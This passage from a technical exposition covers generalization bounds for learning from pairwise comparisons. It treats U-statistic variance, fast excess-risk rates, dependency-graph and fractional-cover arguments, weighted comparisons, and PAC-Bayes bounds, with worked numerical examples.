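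$$\operatorname{Var}(U_n)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\Big(2(n-2)\,\zeta_1+\zeta_2\Big).$$

This is the two-item case of a standard formula. *Sharp upper and lower bounds on the variance of U-statistics* (Nikoo, Zhang and Leung, 2026) gives the formula for functions of any number of items.

Two small examples mark the extremes. Let $X_1,\dots,X_{100}$ be independent and equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance.

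- For the pair function $X+X'$, the item effect is $h_1(x)=x$ and $g$ is zero. Then $\zeta_1=1$, $\zeta_2=2$, and the variance is $\frac{2}{9900}(196+2)=0.04$, which is $4/n$. One matching of 50 pairs also has variance $2/50=0.04$, so the other 4,900 pairs add nothing.
- For the pair function $XX'$, every item averages to zero against a random partner, so $\zeta_1=0$ and $\zeta_2=1$. The variance is $2/9900\approx0.0002$. One matching has variance $1/50=0.02$, which is 99 times as large.

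Most losses lie between these extremes. Dividing $\zeta_2$ by the variance of $U_n$ gives the effective number of comparisons in the sense of precision, meaning the number of independent comparisons whose average would have the same variance:

$$\frac{n(n-1)/2}{1+2(n-2)\,\zeta_1/\zeta_2}.$$

The ratio $\zeta_1/\zeta_2$ is the correlation between the losses of two pairs that share an item. It is at most 1/2, because the variance of $g$, $\zeta_2-2\zeta_1$, cannot be negative. The hard and easy items in the previous section have a ratio of 1/2, which for 1,000 items gives 500 effective comparisons, the size of one matching. When there are no ties, the 0-1 loss of a score independent of the labels has $\zeta_1=1/36$ and $\zeta_2=1/4$, so the ratio is 1/9 and the effective number is about 2,240. A ratio of 0.01 gives about 23,800 effective comparisons.

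Nikoo and colleagues prove bounds which, for pairs, come down to

$$\frac{4\zeta_1}{n}\le\operatorname{Var}(U_n)\le\frac{2\zeta_2}{n},$$

with equality on both sides exactly when $g$ is zero. Hoeffding already had this case, and the 2026 improvement concerns functions of three or more items. For even $n$, the upper limit $2\zeta_2/n$ is the variance of one matching. All pairs are therefore strictly more precise than a matching whenever the loss contains any pair effect at all.

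The gain carries over to tail bounds. Clémençon and colleagues quote an inequality of de la Peña and Giné for the 0-1 loss of a fixed scoring function,

$$P\big(|\hat R(s)-R(s)|>t\big)\le4\exp\Big(-\frac{nt^2}{8\zeta_1+ct}\Big),$$

with an unspecified constant $c$. For small $t$ the exponent is about $nt^2/(8\zeta_1)$, compared with $nt^2/(4\zeta_2)$ in Hoeffding's version for losses of small variance. Since $2\zeta_1\le\zeta_2$, the new exponent is at least as good. For the uninformative score above, it shrinks the margin by a factor of about 2.1.

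### From smaller variance to faster rates

The excess-risk bounds of the previous section shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ because they use the same noise level for every function in the class. But a function nearly as good as the best one usually makes the same mistakes on most pairs, so the difference between their losses varies little, and less training data is needed to tell them apart than in the worst case.

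Let $s^*$ have the lowest risk $R^*$ that any ranking rule can achieve, and let $\Lambda(s)=R(s)-R^*$ be the excess risk of $s$ relative to it. The pair function to study is the difference in losses,

$$q_s(z,z')=\ell(s;z,z')-\ell(s^*;z,z'),$$

whose mean is $\Lambda(s)$. Since the loss of $s^*$ does not depend on $s$, the function that minimizes the empirical risk also minimizes the average of $q_s$ over all pairs. Write $h_s$ for the item effect of $q_s$ and $g_s$ for its pair remainder. The condition that Clémençon and colleagues impose, their Assumption 4, is that for some $c>0$ and some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, every $s$ in the class satisfies

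$$\operatorname{Var}\big(h_s(Z)\big)\le c\,\Lambda(s)^\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this always holds and gives nothing new. With larger $\alpha$, functions close to the best have little item-level noise.

A rough calculation shows what the exponent does. Ignore the remainder $W_n$ for now. A function with excess risk $\Lambda$ can beat $s^*$ on the training data only if $2T_n$ is about $-\Lambda$ or lower. The standard deviation of $2T_n$ is at most $2\sqrt{c\Lambda^\alpha/n}$, so this becomes unlikely once $\Lambda$ is well above that value. Setting the two equal gives

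$$\Lambda=2\sqrt{\frac{c\Lambda^\alpha}{n}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Lambda=\Big(\frac{4c}{n}\Big)^{1/(2-\alpha)}.$$

The rigorous version for a class of VC dimension $V$ is Corollary 6 of the paper. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the minimizer $\hat s$ of the 0-1 loss over all pairs satisfies

$$R(\hat s)-R^*\le2\Big(\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}R(s)-R^*\Big)+C\Big(\frac{V\ln(n/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/(2-\alpha)}.$$

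The table gives the last term without its constant $C$, for $V=10$, a million items and 95% confidence. The final column ignores the logarithm.

| $\alpha$ | Rate in $n$ | Last term without $C$ | Factor in $n$ for a tenfold reduction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.013 | 100 |
| 0.5 | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.0030 | 32 |
| 0.9 | $n^{-0.91}$ | 0.00037 | 13 |
| 1 | $n^{-1}$ | 0.00017 | 10 |

Because the first term has a factor of 2, this bound never falls below 0.10 if the best function in the class has an excess risk of 0.05, whereas the slower bound of the previous section approaches 0.05. Any factor above 1 could replace the 2, but a smaller factor requires a larger $C$. The faster rate therefore helps only if the class contains a function close to the best possible.

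### Why the remainder is small

Corollary 6 follows from a more general result, Theorem 5, which has one group of terms for the remainder and one term for the item effects. Give each item a random sign $\varepsilon_i$ and define three quantities, with all sums over distinct items:

$$G_1=\sup_s\Big|\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_jg_s(Z_i,Z_j)\Big|,\quad G_2=\sup_s\sup_{\|a\|\le1}\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_ia_jg_s(Z_i,Z_j),\quad G_3=\sup_{s,k}\Big|\sum_i\varepsilon_ig_s(Z_i,Z_k)\Big|.$$

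Theorem 5 states that, under Assumption 4 and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk of $\hat s$ is at most twice that of the best function in the class plus a constant times

$$\frac{\mathbb E G_1+\mathbb E G_2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}+\mathbb E G_3\ln(1/\delta)}{n^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n+\rho^2\ln(1/\delta).$$

Together, all terms except the last bound the largest value of $|W_n|$ over the class. The last term comes from the item effects, and $\rho$ solves $\sqrt n\,\rho^2=\phi(\rho^\alpha)$. Here $\phi(\sigma)$ bounds $\sqrt n$ times the difference between the item averages of two functions within distance $\sigma$ of each other. For a VC class, $\phi(\sigma)$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{V\ln n}$. Solving for $\rho^2$ gives $(V\ln n/n)^{1/(2-\alpha)}$, the same power as in the rough calculation.

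For a single function, $W_n$ is of order $1/n$ because its terms are uncorrelated. Controlling it for all functions at once is harder, because ordinary symmetrization fails when pairs share items. Clémençon and colleagues instead assign random signs to items and give each pair the product of its two items' signs. For degenerate functions, this changes the expected largest sum by at most a factor of 4.

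The product $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ uses the same list of signs twice, so the terms remain dependent. Decoupling removes this dependence by replacing the second list with a fresh one, $\varepsilon'_j$, at the cost of a constant factor, 8 in this proof. The sum becomes

$$\sum_j\varepsilon'_j\Big(\sum_i\varepsilon_ig_s(Z_i,Z_j)\Big).$$

Once we fix the items and the first list of signs, the double sum is a sum of independent terms. Each inner sum has size about $\sqrt n$, and adding $n$ of them with random signs multiplies the size by $\sqrt n$, so the total is of order $n$. Dividing by the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs leaves order $1/n$. Decoupling has little effect on the size of the sum. For example, with the pair function $XX'$ and $n=100$, the sum of $X_iX_j$ over ordered pairs has a standard deviation of 141, compared with 99.5 when an independent second list $X'_j$ replaces $X_j$.

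Theorem 11 turns this into a tail bound. Let $G$ be the largest absolute sum of $g_s$ over ordered pairs, and let $F$ bound the absolute value of every $g_s$. Then

$$P(G>C\,\mathbb EG_1+t)\le\exp\Big(-\frac1C\min\Big\{\Big(\frac{t}{\mathbb EG_2}\Big)^2,\ \frac{t}{\mathbb EG_3+Fn},\ \Big(\frac{t}{F\sqrt n}\Big)^{2/3},\ \Big(\frac tF\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}\Big).$$

For a VC class, $\mathbb EG_1$ is at most of order $nV$, $\mathbb EG_2$ of order $n\sqrt V$ and $\mathbb EG_3$ of order $\sqrt{nV}$. After division by $n^2$, the remainder is of order $(V+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, which is at most a constant times the item term in Corollary 6. The theorem gives no numerical guarantees because $C$ is unspecified, and the authors think the constants their proof would give are far from the best possible.

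### Two-class ranking

Suppose items are either relevant or irrelevant, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an item with features $x$ is relevant. The best scoring function ranks items by $\eta$. Ordering a pair differently from it costs only as much as the two probabilities differ:

$$\Lambda(s)=\mathbb E\big[\,|\eta(X)-\eta(X')|\;\mathbb 1_D\,\big],$$

where $D$ is the event that $s$ and $\eta$ order the pair differently. A learner that struggles to order two items with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51 therefore loses almost nothing.

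Assumption 4 holds if a typical item has few others with nearly the same probability of relevance. The exact condition is that, for every $x$,

$$\mathbb E\,|\eta(x)-\eta(X')|^{-\alpha}\le c.$$

The proof is short. The variance of the item effect is at most the average over $X$ of $P(D\mid X)^2$. Write $\Delta=|\eta(X)-\eta(X')|$ and split $\mathbb 1_D$ into $\mathbb 1_D\Delta^{\alpha/2}$ times $\Delta^{-\alpha/2}$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

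$$P(D\mid X)^2\le\mathbb E[\mathbb 1_D\Delta^\alpha\mid X]\;\mathbb E[\Delta^{-\alpha}\mid X]\le c\,\mathbb E[\mathbb 1_D\Delta^\alpha\mid X].$$

Averaging over $X$ and applying Jensen's inequality to the power $\alpha$ bounds the variance by $c\,\Lambda(s)^\alpha$.

The condition is mild for every $\alpha$ below 1. If $\eta(X)$ has a density of at most $b$ on $[0,1]$, the expectation is at most

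$$b\int_0^1|\eta(x)-u|^{-\alpha}\,du\le\frac{2b}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1-\epsilon$, the last term of the excess-risk bound becomes a constant times $(b/\epsilon)\,(V\ln(n/\delta)/n)^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$. The constant does not depend on $\epsilon$, so we can choose $\epsilon=1/\ln n$, which gives a rate of order $bV(\ln n)^2/n$. At $\alpha=1$, the integral diverges and the condition fails even for a differentiable $\eta$ with $X$ uniform on $[0,1]$. It also fails if a positive fraction of items have the same probability of relevance.

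### When all pairs pay

The proof above used the variance of the item effect. With only one matching of disjoint pairs, we can't separate the item effect from the pair effect, so the noise depends on the variance of $q_s$ for a whole pair, which can be as large as a constant times $P(D)$. Clémençon and colleagues note in their Remark 4 that the same reasoning for disjoint pairs would need $|\eta(x)-\eta(x')|\ge c$ for all $x\ne x'$, which is possible only if $\eta(X)$ has a discrete distribution.

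That strong condition is the price of the rate $1/n$. Under a bounded density, disjoint pairs still get an intermediate rate. For any $t>0$, the event $D$ requires either that the two probabilities lie within $t$ of each other, which has probability at most $2bt$, or that the pair contributes at least $t$ to the excess risk, which has probability at most $\Lambda/t$. The best choice of $t$ gives

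$$P(D)\le2bt+\frac{\Lambda}{t}=2\sqrt{2b\Lambda}.$$

So disjoint pairs satisfy the analogous condition with $\alpha=1/2$ and achieve $n^{-2/3}$, while all pairs achieve nearly $n^{-1}$.

The gap is large at ordinary sample sizes in the following example. Let $\eta(X)$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, so that ranking by $\eta$ has a risk of 1/12, or 0.0833. A second scoring function puts every item in the correct tenth of the range but reverses the order within each tenth. The two functions disagree on 10% of all pairs, but the second has an excess risk of only 0.0033 because, for those pairs, the two orders are almost equally likely to be wrong. For the difference in losses, $\zeta_2\approx0.0335$ and $\zeta_1\approx0.00055$.

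With 1,000 items, the average difference over all pairs has a standard deviation of 0.0015, less than half the true difference of 0.0033. Over one matching, the standard deviation is 0.0082, more than twice the true difference. A matching would need about 29,000 items to be as precise as all pairs are with 1,000.

The advantage does not extend to every fast rate. Suppose labels are noiseless, so that $y=m(x)$ for some unknown function $m$. Then $R^*=0$, $q_s$ is the 0-1 loss itself, and its variance is at most its mean $R(s)$. Assumption 4 holds with $c=1$ and $\alpha=1$, and

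$$R(\hat s)\le2\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}R(s)+C\,\frac{V\ln(n/\delta)}n.$$

But this argument bounds the variance of the whole pair function, and the same bound holds for disjoint pairs, so a single matching achieves the same rate here, though possibly with a worse constant.

Using all pairs also helps when the labels are noisy numbers. Let $Y=m(X)+\sigma(X)\xi$, where $\xi$ is standard normal noise. If $\sigma$ is constant, the probability that one item has the higher label is a normal CDF of the difference $m(x)-m(x')$, much as the Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic function of the difference in rewards. Clémençon and colleagues show that Assumption 4 holds for every $\alpha<1$ if $m(X)$ has a bounded density and $\sigma$ is bounded. In this model an item keeps the same noisy label in every comparison, whereas a human judge may add new noise to each one.

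A learner can also get fast rates using only some of the pairs. For a finite class that contains the best rule, *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* shows that about $n^{2/(2-\alpha)}$ randomly sampled pairs preserve the rate. With 10,000 items and $\alpha=1/2$, that is about 215,000 of the 50 million pairs, up to a constant. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the required number approaches $n^2$.

### Other losses and model classes

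Theorem 5 concerns an exact minimizer of the 0-1 loss, which is hard to compute even for linear functions, and Corollary 6 requires a finite VC dimension. Later work extends fast rates to the losses and models that practitioners use. But most of this work relies on properties of the whole pair function, so its rates do not depend on the reduced variance of all pairs.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning*, treat any loss that changes at a bounded rate with the prediction, such as the hinge, logistic and squared losses on a bounded range. The model class need not be convex, which admits neural networks, and one version of the theorem covers classes of infinite VC dimension, such as those of kernel methods. Their condition is

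$$\mathbb E\,q_s(Z,Z')^2\le c\,\Lambda(s)^\alpha,$$

and the rate for classes of finite complexity is again $(V\ln n/n)^{1/(2-\alpha)}$. Because $\mathbb E\,q_s^2$ is at least the variance of the item effect, this condition implies Assumption 4 and is stronger. In two-class ranking with a bounded density, for example, it guarantees only $\alpha=1/2$.

For the squared loss on label differences, $(f(x,x')-(y-y'))^2$, the stronger condition holds with $\alpha=1$ whenever the labels are bounded. Zhou and colleagues fit a ReLU network that changes sign when its two inputs are swapped, as the best predictor does. If the expected label is a function of $d$ features with $k$ bounded derivatives, the excess risk is of order $n^{-2k/(2k+d)}$ up to logarithms. This matches the best possible rate for ordinary regression on $n$ independent examples, so the dependence between pairs does not worsen the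 exponent. With $k=2$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$ for 4 features and $n^{-0.29}$ for 10.

The theorem also sets the size of the network, which is about 1,100 nonzero weights for 4 features, $k=2$ and a million items. It assumes that training finds the exact minimizer, and it gives no guarantee for networks with more weights than training items.

A different route to fast rates goes through the shape of the risk as a function of the model's parameters. In *Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning* (2021), Li and Liu study losses that are not convex in the parameters $w$, where a training procedure may stop at a point that is not a global minimum. Without further conditions, they bound only the gradient of the population risk at the empirical minimizer, by order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ parameters. A small gradient does not by itself imply a small risk. They therefore add the Polyak-Łojasiewicz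 condition, under which a point with a small gradient must have nearly minimal risk:

$$R(w)-R(w^*)\le\frac1{2\mu}\|\nabla R(w)\|^2,$$

where $w^*$ minimizes the population risk. Sampling noise leaves a gradient of order $1/\sqrt n$ at the empirical minimizer, and the condition squares it. The excess risk is then of order

$$\frac{\ln^2(1/\delta)}{n^2}+\frac{\mathbb E\|\nabla\ell(w^*;Z,Z')\|^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

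If the expected squared gradient at $w^*$ is of order $1/n$, the rate improves to $1/n^2$. For that, the best model must fit almost every pair nearly perfectly, which is implausible when judges disagree about the same comparison. The result also needs $n$ to exceed a constant times $d/\mu^2$, which again excludes models with far more parameters than training items. Because the leading term contains the squared gradient for a whole pair, it would have the same form for a single matching (a set of pairs that share no items).

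The most recent extension, by Therezien and colleagues, uses the attributes of two items to predict a chosen quantile of the items' similarity score. They apply it to face photographs to learn which attributes, such as image quality or a difference in age, are associated with unusually low scores between two photographs of the same person. They train with the pinball loss, which penalizes each unit of error by $\tau$ when the prediction is too low and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high, and whose minimizer is the $\tau$-quantile.

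Suppose that the score's density, given the attributes, is at least $\nu$ near the target quantile. Then the variance of the item effect is at most

$$\frac{2\max(\tau,1-\tau)^2}{\nu}\,\Lambda,$$

which is Assumption 4 with $\alpha=1$. If the class has VC dimension $V$ and contains the true quantile function, the excess risk is of order $V\ln n/n$. For $\tau=0.95$ and $\nu=0.5$, the factor in front of $\Lambda$ is 3.6. Extreme quantiles usually lie where the density is low, so $\nu$ is small there and the guarantee weakens.

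The proof applies the density condition even to predictions far from the true quantile, where the condition gives no lower bound. For bounded predictions, fixing this step changes the constant but not the rate. Therezien and colleagues attribute the fast rate to the reduced variance of the item effects and present it as specific to pairs. But their proof bounds the variance of the item effect by the second moment of the whole pair function, and this bound would give the same rate for disjoint pairs. Their theorem therefore establishes a fast rate for pairwise quantile regression, but not that the rate requires all pairs.

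## Counting dependence with a graph of overlapping pairs

Both of Hoeffding's decompositions start from the loss on every pair of items. Real comparison sets usually have gaps because labellers judge only some pairs, and some items appear much more often than others. Usunier and colleagues allow any list of comparisons. They build a graph that connects comparisons sharing an item, cover it with sets of independent comparisons, apply standard bounds to each set and combine the results. Janson had done this for sums of losses, and they extended it to the largest deviation over a class of functions.

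### Covering the comparisons with independent sets

A dependency graph has one vertex for each comparison and an edge between any two that are not independent. If the items are independent, we can build the graph from the list of comparisons by joining any two that share an item. Zhang and Amini's reason for using graphs is that building one is usually much easier than estimating how strongly two data points depend on each other.

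An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, which here means a set of comparisons in which no two share an item. A fractional cover gives each independent set $C_j$ a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1, so that the weights of the sets containing any given comparison add up to 1. The fractional chromatic number $\chi$ is the smallest total weight of any fractional cover. If all weights are 0 or 1, the cover is a colouring in which overlapping comparisons get different colours, and its total weight is the number of colours.

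Fractional weights can give a smaller total than a colouring. The five comparisons AB, BC, CD, DE and EA form a ring, and colouring them takes three colours. They also contain five independent sets of two, such as AB with CD, and each comparison belongs to two of these sets. If each set gets a weight of 1/2, the weights on each comparison sum to 1 and the total weight is $\chi=5/2$.

Because the weights at each comparison add up to 1, any sum over comparisons splits into sums over independent sets:

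$$\sum_{k=1}^N\ell_k=\sum_jw_j\sum_{k\in C_j}\ell_k,\qquad\text{and in particular}\qquad\sum_jw_j|C_j|=N.$$

Fix a scoring function with losses in $[0,1]$ and put $D_k=R(s)-\ell_k$. For any positive numbers $p_j$ that add up to 1, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda\sum_kD_k}\le\sum_jp_j\,\mathbb E\exp\Big(\frac{\lambda w_j}{p_j}\sum_{k\in C_j}D_k\Big)\le\sum_jp_j\exp\Big(\frac{\lambda^2w_j^2|C_j|}{8p_j^2}\Big).$$

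The second step is the usual product step, which is legitimate because the terms within $C_j$ are independent. Choosing $p_j$ proportional to $w_j\sqrt{|C_j|}$ makes all the exponents equal, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds them by $\lambda^2\chi N/8$. Markov's inequality with $\lambda=4t/\chi$ then gives Janson's inequality:

$$P\big(R(s)-\hat R(s)\ge t\big)\le e^{-2Nt^2/\chi}.$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality with $N/\chi$ in place of $N$, so $N/\chi$ is the effective number of comparisons in the bound.

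### From one function to a class

As with matchings, the largest deviation over a class is at most a weighted sum of the largest deviations on the independent sets, and symmetrization is safe within each set. This leads Usunier and colleagues to the fractional Rademacher complexity. Without the factor of 2 that they include in the definition, it is

$$\mathfrak R^*_N(\mathcal F)=\frac1N\,\mathbb E\sum_jw_j\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{k\in C_j}\varepsilon_kf(W_k).$$

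Their Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ with values in $[0,1]$ satisfies

$$\mathbb Ef\le\frac1N\sum_kf(W_k)+2\,\mathfrak R^*_N(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\chi\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The complexity term also depends on $N/\chi$. If the ordinary complexity on any $k$ points is at most $M/\sqrt k$, then the fractional complexity is at most $M\sqrt{\chi/N}$. A bound of order $1/\sqrt N$ for independent comparisons therefore holds for dependent ones with $N/\chi$ in place of $N$.

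*Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations* (London, Huang and Getoor, 2013) states a version of the bound that uses the ordinary complexity on all $N$ comparisons, which can be far smaller than the fractional complexity. The proof exchanges overlapping comparisons one at a time, which changes the joint distribution, and the theorem is false as stated. Suppose labellers compare each of 1,000 reference items with 100 other items that appear nowhere else, and the class contains every 0-1 function of the reference item alone. If the features are continuous, one function in the class is 0 on the 1,000 training references and 1 everywhere else. Its training average is 0 and its expected value is 1, but the theorem limits its expected value to about 0.12 at 95% confidence. The bound with the fractional complexity is above 1, so this example does not contradict it. The error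 does not affect the paper's results about the graph itself.

### All pairs, and positives against negatives

When the comparisons are all pairs of $n$ items, $\chi$ is the number of rounds in a round-robin tournament with $n$ players. The tournament takes $n-1$ rounds of $n/2$ games if $n$ is even, and $n$ rounds if $n$ is odd, because one player then sits out each round. No player plays twice in a round, so each round is an independent set and $\chi$ is at most the number of rounds. It cannot be lower, because no independent set has more than $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ comparisons. Hence $N/\chi=\lfloor n/2\rfloor$, the same sample size as in the matching argument. For 1,000 items, $\chi=999$ and $N/\chi=500$.

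When every positive is compared with every negative, $\chi$ is the size of the larger class. All comparisons that contain one item of the smaller class overlap, so each needs its own set, and there are as many of them as there are items in the larger class. That many sets are also enough, because we can match each item of the smaller class with a different item of the larger class and rotate the partners to get the next set. As with regrouping, the effective number of comparisons in the bound is the size of the smaller class, $n_{\min}$.

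Usunier and colleagues use this for linear scores with weight vectors of length at most $B$. Let $D$ be the root-mean-square length of the feature differences over the training pairs. At confidence $1-\delta$, the misordering rate on new pairs exceeds the average hinge loss on the training pairs, capped at 1 per pair, by at most

$$\frac{2BD}{\sqrt{n_{\min}}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_{\min}}}.$$

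With $B=D=1$, 10,000 positives and at least as many negatives, this is $0.020+0.041=0.061$ at 95% confidence. Every term can be computed from the training data, whereas the earlier AUC bound depends on the rank-shatter coefficient of the class.

Some tasks have several labels, each with its own graph. Wu, Li and Yin (2023), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Macro-AUC in Multi-label Learning*, bound the average AUC over the labels. The effective number in their confidence term is $n$ divided by the average of $1/\tau$ over the labels, where $\tau$ is the share of items in a label's smaller class. With 10,000 items and ten balanced labels, the effective number is 5,000. If one of the ten labels applies to only 1% of the items, it falls to about 850. *Sharper Risk Bound for Multi-Task Learning with Multi-Graph Dependent Data* (2025) develops concentration inequalities for several tasks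 that each have their own dependency graph.

### Four designs with six comparisons

Designs with the same number of comparisons can have very different values of $\chi$. The table shows four ways to arrange six comparisons. The last column gives the one-sided 95% confidence margin for one fixed scoring function, with losses in $[0,1]$, when the data consist of 1,000 separate copies of the design (6,000 comparisons).

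| Design | Items | $\chi$ | $N/\chi$ | Margin with 1,000 copies |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Six disjoint pairs | 12 | 1 | 6 | 0.016 |
| Ring of six items, each compared with its two neighbours | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.022 |
| All pairs of four items | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.027 |
| One item against six others | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.039 |

In the ring, every second comparison can go into the same set, so two sets are enough. All pairs of four items split into the three matchings described earlier. In the last design, every comparison contains the same item, so no two can share a set, and $N/\chi$ stays at 1 however many opponents the item has.

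The last design arises when we compare one reference response with many others. If the reward model scores the reference too high, it may get most of these comparisons wrong, and we can't find out by adding opponents whether it also scores other responses too high. Once we fix the reference, the opponents are independent and Hoeffding's inequality applies with the full $N$, but it bounds only the model's error on comparisons with that reference, not its error on two fresh responses.

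Using many references removes most of the problem. Zhang and Amini treat an equivalent case, multi-class classification, where a model should score the true class of each example above all the others. With 10,000 examples and 100 classes there are 990,000 comparisons, but $\chi=99$ and $N/\chi=10{,}000$, the number of examples. Similarly, 1,000 independent references with six opponents each give an effective number of 1,000 in the bound, and 6,000 references with one opponent each give 6,000. These counts account only for dependence from shared responses, but responses to the same prompt are also dependent for another reason.

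### Weak and strong dependence

A dependency graph has the same edge between two comparisons whether their correlation is 0.5 or 0.001, so $N/\chi$ is a worst case, as with regrouping. The precision formula for all pairs extends to other designs. If each comparison overlaps with $v$ others, and $r=\zeta_1/\zeta_2$ is again the correlation between two losses that share an item, then the average loss is as precise as an average of

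$$\frac{N}{1+vr}$$

independent comparisons. At the largest possible correlation for a symmetric loss, $r=1/2$, the effective number in precision is 3 for the ring and 2 for all pairs of four items, exactly $N/\chi$. For the 0-1 loss of a score that is independent of the labels, $r=1/9$ and the numbers rise to 4.9 and 4.2.

When one reference item is compared with six others, the effective number of pairs, measured by precision, is 1.7 at $r=1/2$ and 3.9 at $r=1/9$. It falls to 1 only if the loss depends on the reference alone, which requires a loss that treats the reference differently from its opponents. At $r=1/9$, the effective number never exceeds 9, however many opponents we add.

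Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies*, also point out that dependency graphs give loose results when the dependence is weak. They model dependence as fading with distance in the graph and cover the data with sets whose members lie a chosen number of steps apart. Their bound depends on how fast the dependence fades and how many sets the cover needs. This suits data such as house prices, where each price is most similar to those of close neighbours. It helps less with comparisons of independent items, because two comparisons without a common item are independent and all the looseness comes from pairs of comparisons that share one.

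### Weighting the comparisons

The dependency graph also leaves out which item two comparisons share. Wang, Guo and Ramon (2014) showed in *Learning from Networked Examples* that this omission makes the bound looser than necessary. For example, any two of the comparisons AB, BC and CA share an item, and so do any two of AB, AC and AD. Both sets therefore have the same dependency graph, a triangle, with $\chi=3$ and $N/\chi=1$. But A occurs three times in the second set, while no item occurs more than twice in the first.

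For the first set, applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality twice gives, for nonnegative functions of independent items,

$$\mathbb E\big[f(A,B)\,g(B,C)\,h(C,A)\big]\le\big(\mathbb Ef^2\;\mathbb Eg^2\;\mathbb Eh^2\big)^{1/2}.$$

We can use this inequality in place of the product step in Hoeffding's proof, taking $f$, $g$ and $h$ to be the exponentials of the three losses. The effective number in the bound is then 1.5 instead of 1.

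The general result uses a fractional matching, which gives each comparison a weight $v_k\ge0$ such that the weights of the comparisons containing any one item add up to at most 1. If $\hat R_v$ is the average loss with these weights, then

$$P\big(R(s)-\hat R_v(s)\ge t\big)\le\exp\Big(-2t^2\sum_kv_k\Big).$$

Let $d$ be the largest number of comparisons that contain the same item. Equal weights of $1/d$ always satisfy the condition, so the plain average has an effective number of at least $N/d$ in the bound. This is never worse than $N/\chi$, because $d$ comparisons that share an item all overlap, so $\chi\ge d$. The difference is usually small. For all pairs of 1,001 items, $N/d$ is 500.5 and $N/\chi$ is 500.

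Unequal weights matter more when a few items appear in many more comparisons than the rest. Suppose that 1,000 comparisons are all disjoint except for two that share an item. Then $\chi=2$ and $N/\chi=500$, but dropping one of the two leaves 999 independent comparisons. The bound uses the data poorly, since it improves when we discard a comparison. Giving the two overlapping comparisons a weight of 1/2 each and the others a weight of 1 keeps all the data and gives an effective number of 999. The best weights solve a linear program, and Wang and colleagues show that with these weights, extra comparisons never reduce the effective number.

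Dropping comparisons until the rest are independent is sometimes worse than keeping them all. With 1,000 separate triangles of comparisons like AB, BC and CA, dropping keeps at most one comparison per triangle, or 1,000 in total. Keeping all 3,000 gives an effective number of 1,500.

The choice of comparisons must also not depend on their losses, unless the bound accounts for this. Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, extend their bound to the best subset chosen after seeing the losses, which adds the logarithm of the number of possible subsets. For example, choosing which one of 1,000 comparisons to drop adds $\ln1000\approx6.9$ to a confidence term of $\ln20\approx3.0$, whereas a choice based only on the graph adds nothing.

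### Any design of comparisons

If every item appears equally often, then $d=2N/n$ and $N/d=n/2$, regardless of the number of comparisons. London and colleagues show that such balanced designs are the best case for a bound that depends on $d$. If 1,000 items each appear in 20 comparisons, $N=10{,}000$ and the effective number in the bound is 500. If labellers draw the 10,000 comparisons at random, some items appear more often by chance. Their estimate for random designs gives an upper limit of 44 for $d$ at 95% confidence, which reduces the guaranteed effective number to about 227.

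*Concentration Inequalities for Incomplete U-statistics over Arbitrary Sampling Graphs* (Ke, 2026) uses Vizing's theorem to derive tail bounds for any fixed design. By this theorem, $d+1$ colours are always enough to colour the comparisons so that no two of the same colour share an item. For losses in $[0,1]$ this gives an effective number of $N/(d+1)$, slightly below $N/d$. The bounds also cover unbounded losses whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The items may have different distributions, and each comparison may have its own pair function. Ke lists Bradley-Terry models with arbitrary comparison graphs among the applications.

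Ke also gives a version for losses with a small variance, which requires colour classes of nearly equal size. In the balanced design above, for a scoring function that misorders 2% of pairs, the margin is 0.056 using only the range of the loss and 0.018 using its variance. These inequalities hold for a scoring function fixed in advance, so a learned one still needs an argument that covers the whole class of scoring functions.

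### PAC-Bayes bounds

Ralaivola and colleagues carry the covering argument over to PAC-Bayes bounds, which replace the richness of the class with the distance between two distributions over scoring functions. The learner chooses a prior $Q_0$ before seeing the data and a posterior $Q$ afterwards, and draws a function from $Q$ for each prediction. Let $\hat e$ and $e$ be the average training and population 0-1 risks of functions drawn from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

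$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e\,\|\,e)\le\frac{\chi}{N}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0)+\ln\frac{N/\chi+1}{\delta}\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\mathrm{kl}(\hat e\|e)$ is the same divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities $\hat e$ and $e$. Setting $\chi=1$ gives the standard bound for independent data. The proof applies the standard argument to each independent set and combines the results with Jensen's inequality.

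For linear scores, a convenient choice is a standard normal prior over weight vectors, with the posterior equal to the prior shifted by a distance $\mu$. The divergence is then $\mu^2/2$ for any number of features. With $\mu=10$, all pairs of 10,000 items and a training error of 5%, the bound on the population risk is 9.2% at 95% confidence, whereas treating the 50 million pairs as independent would give 5.04%. The bound applies to the randomized predictor, and a majority vote over functions drawn from $Q$ has at most twice its error.

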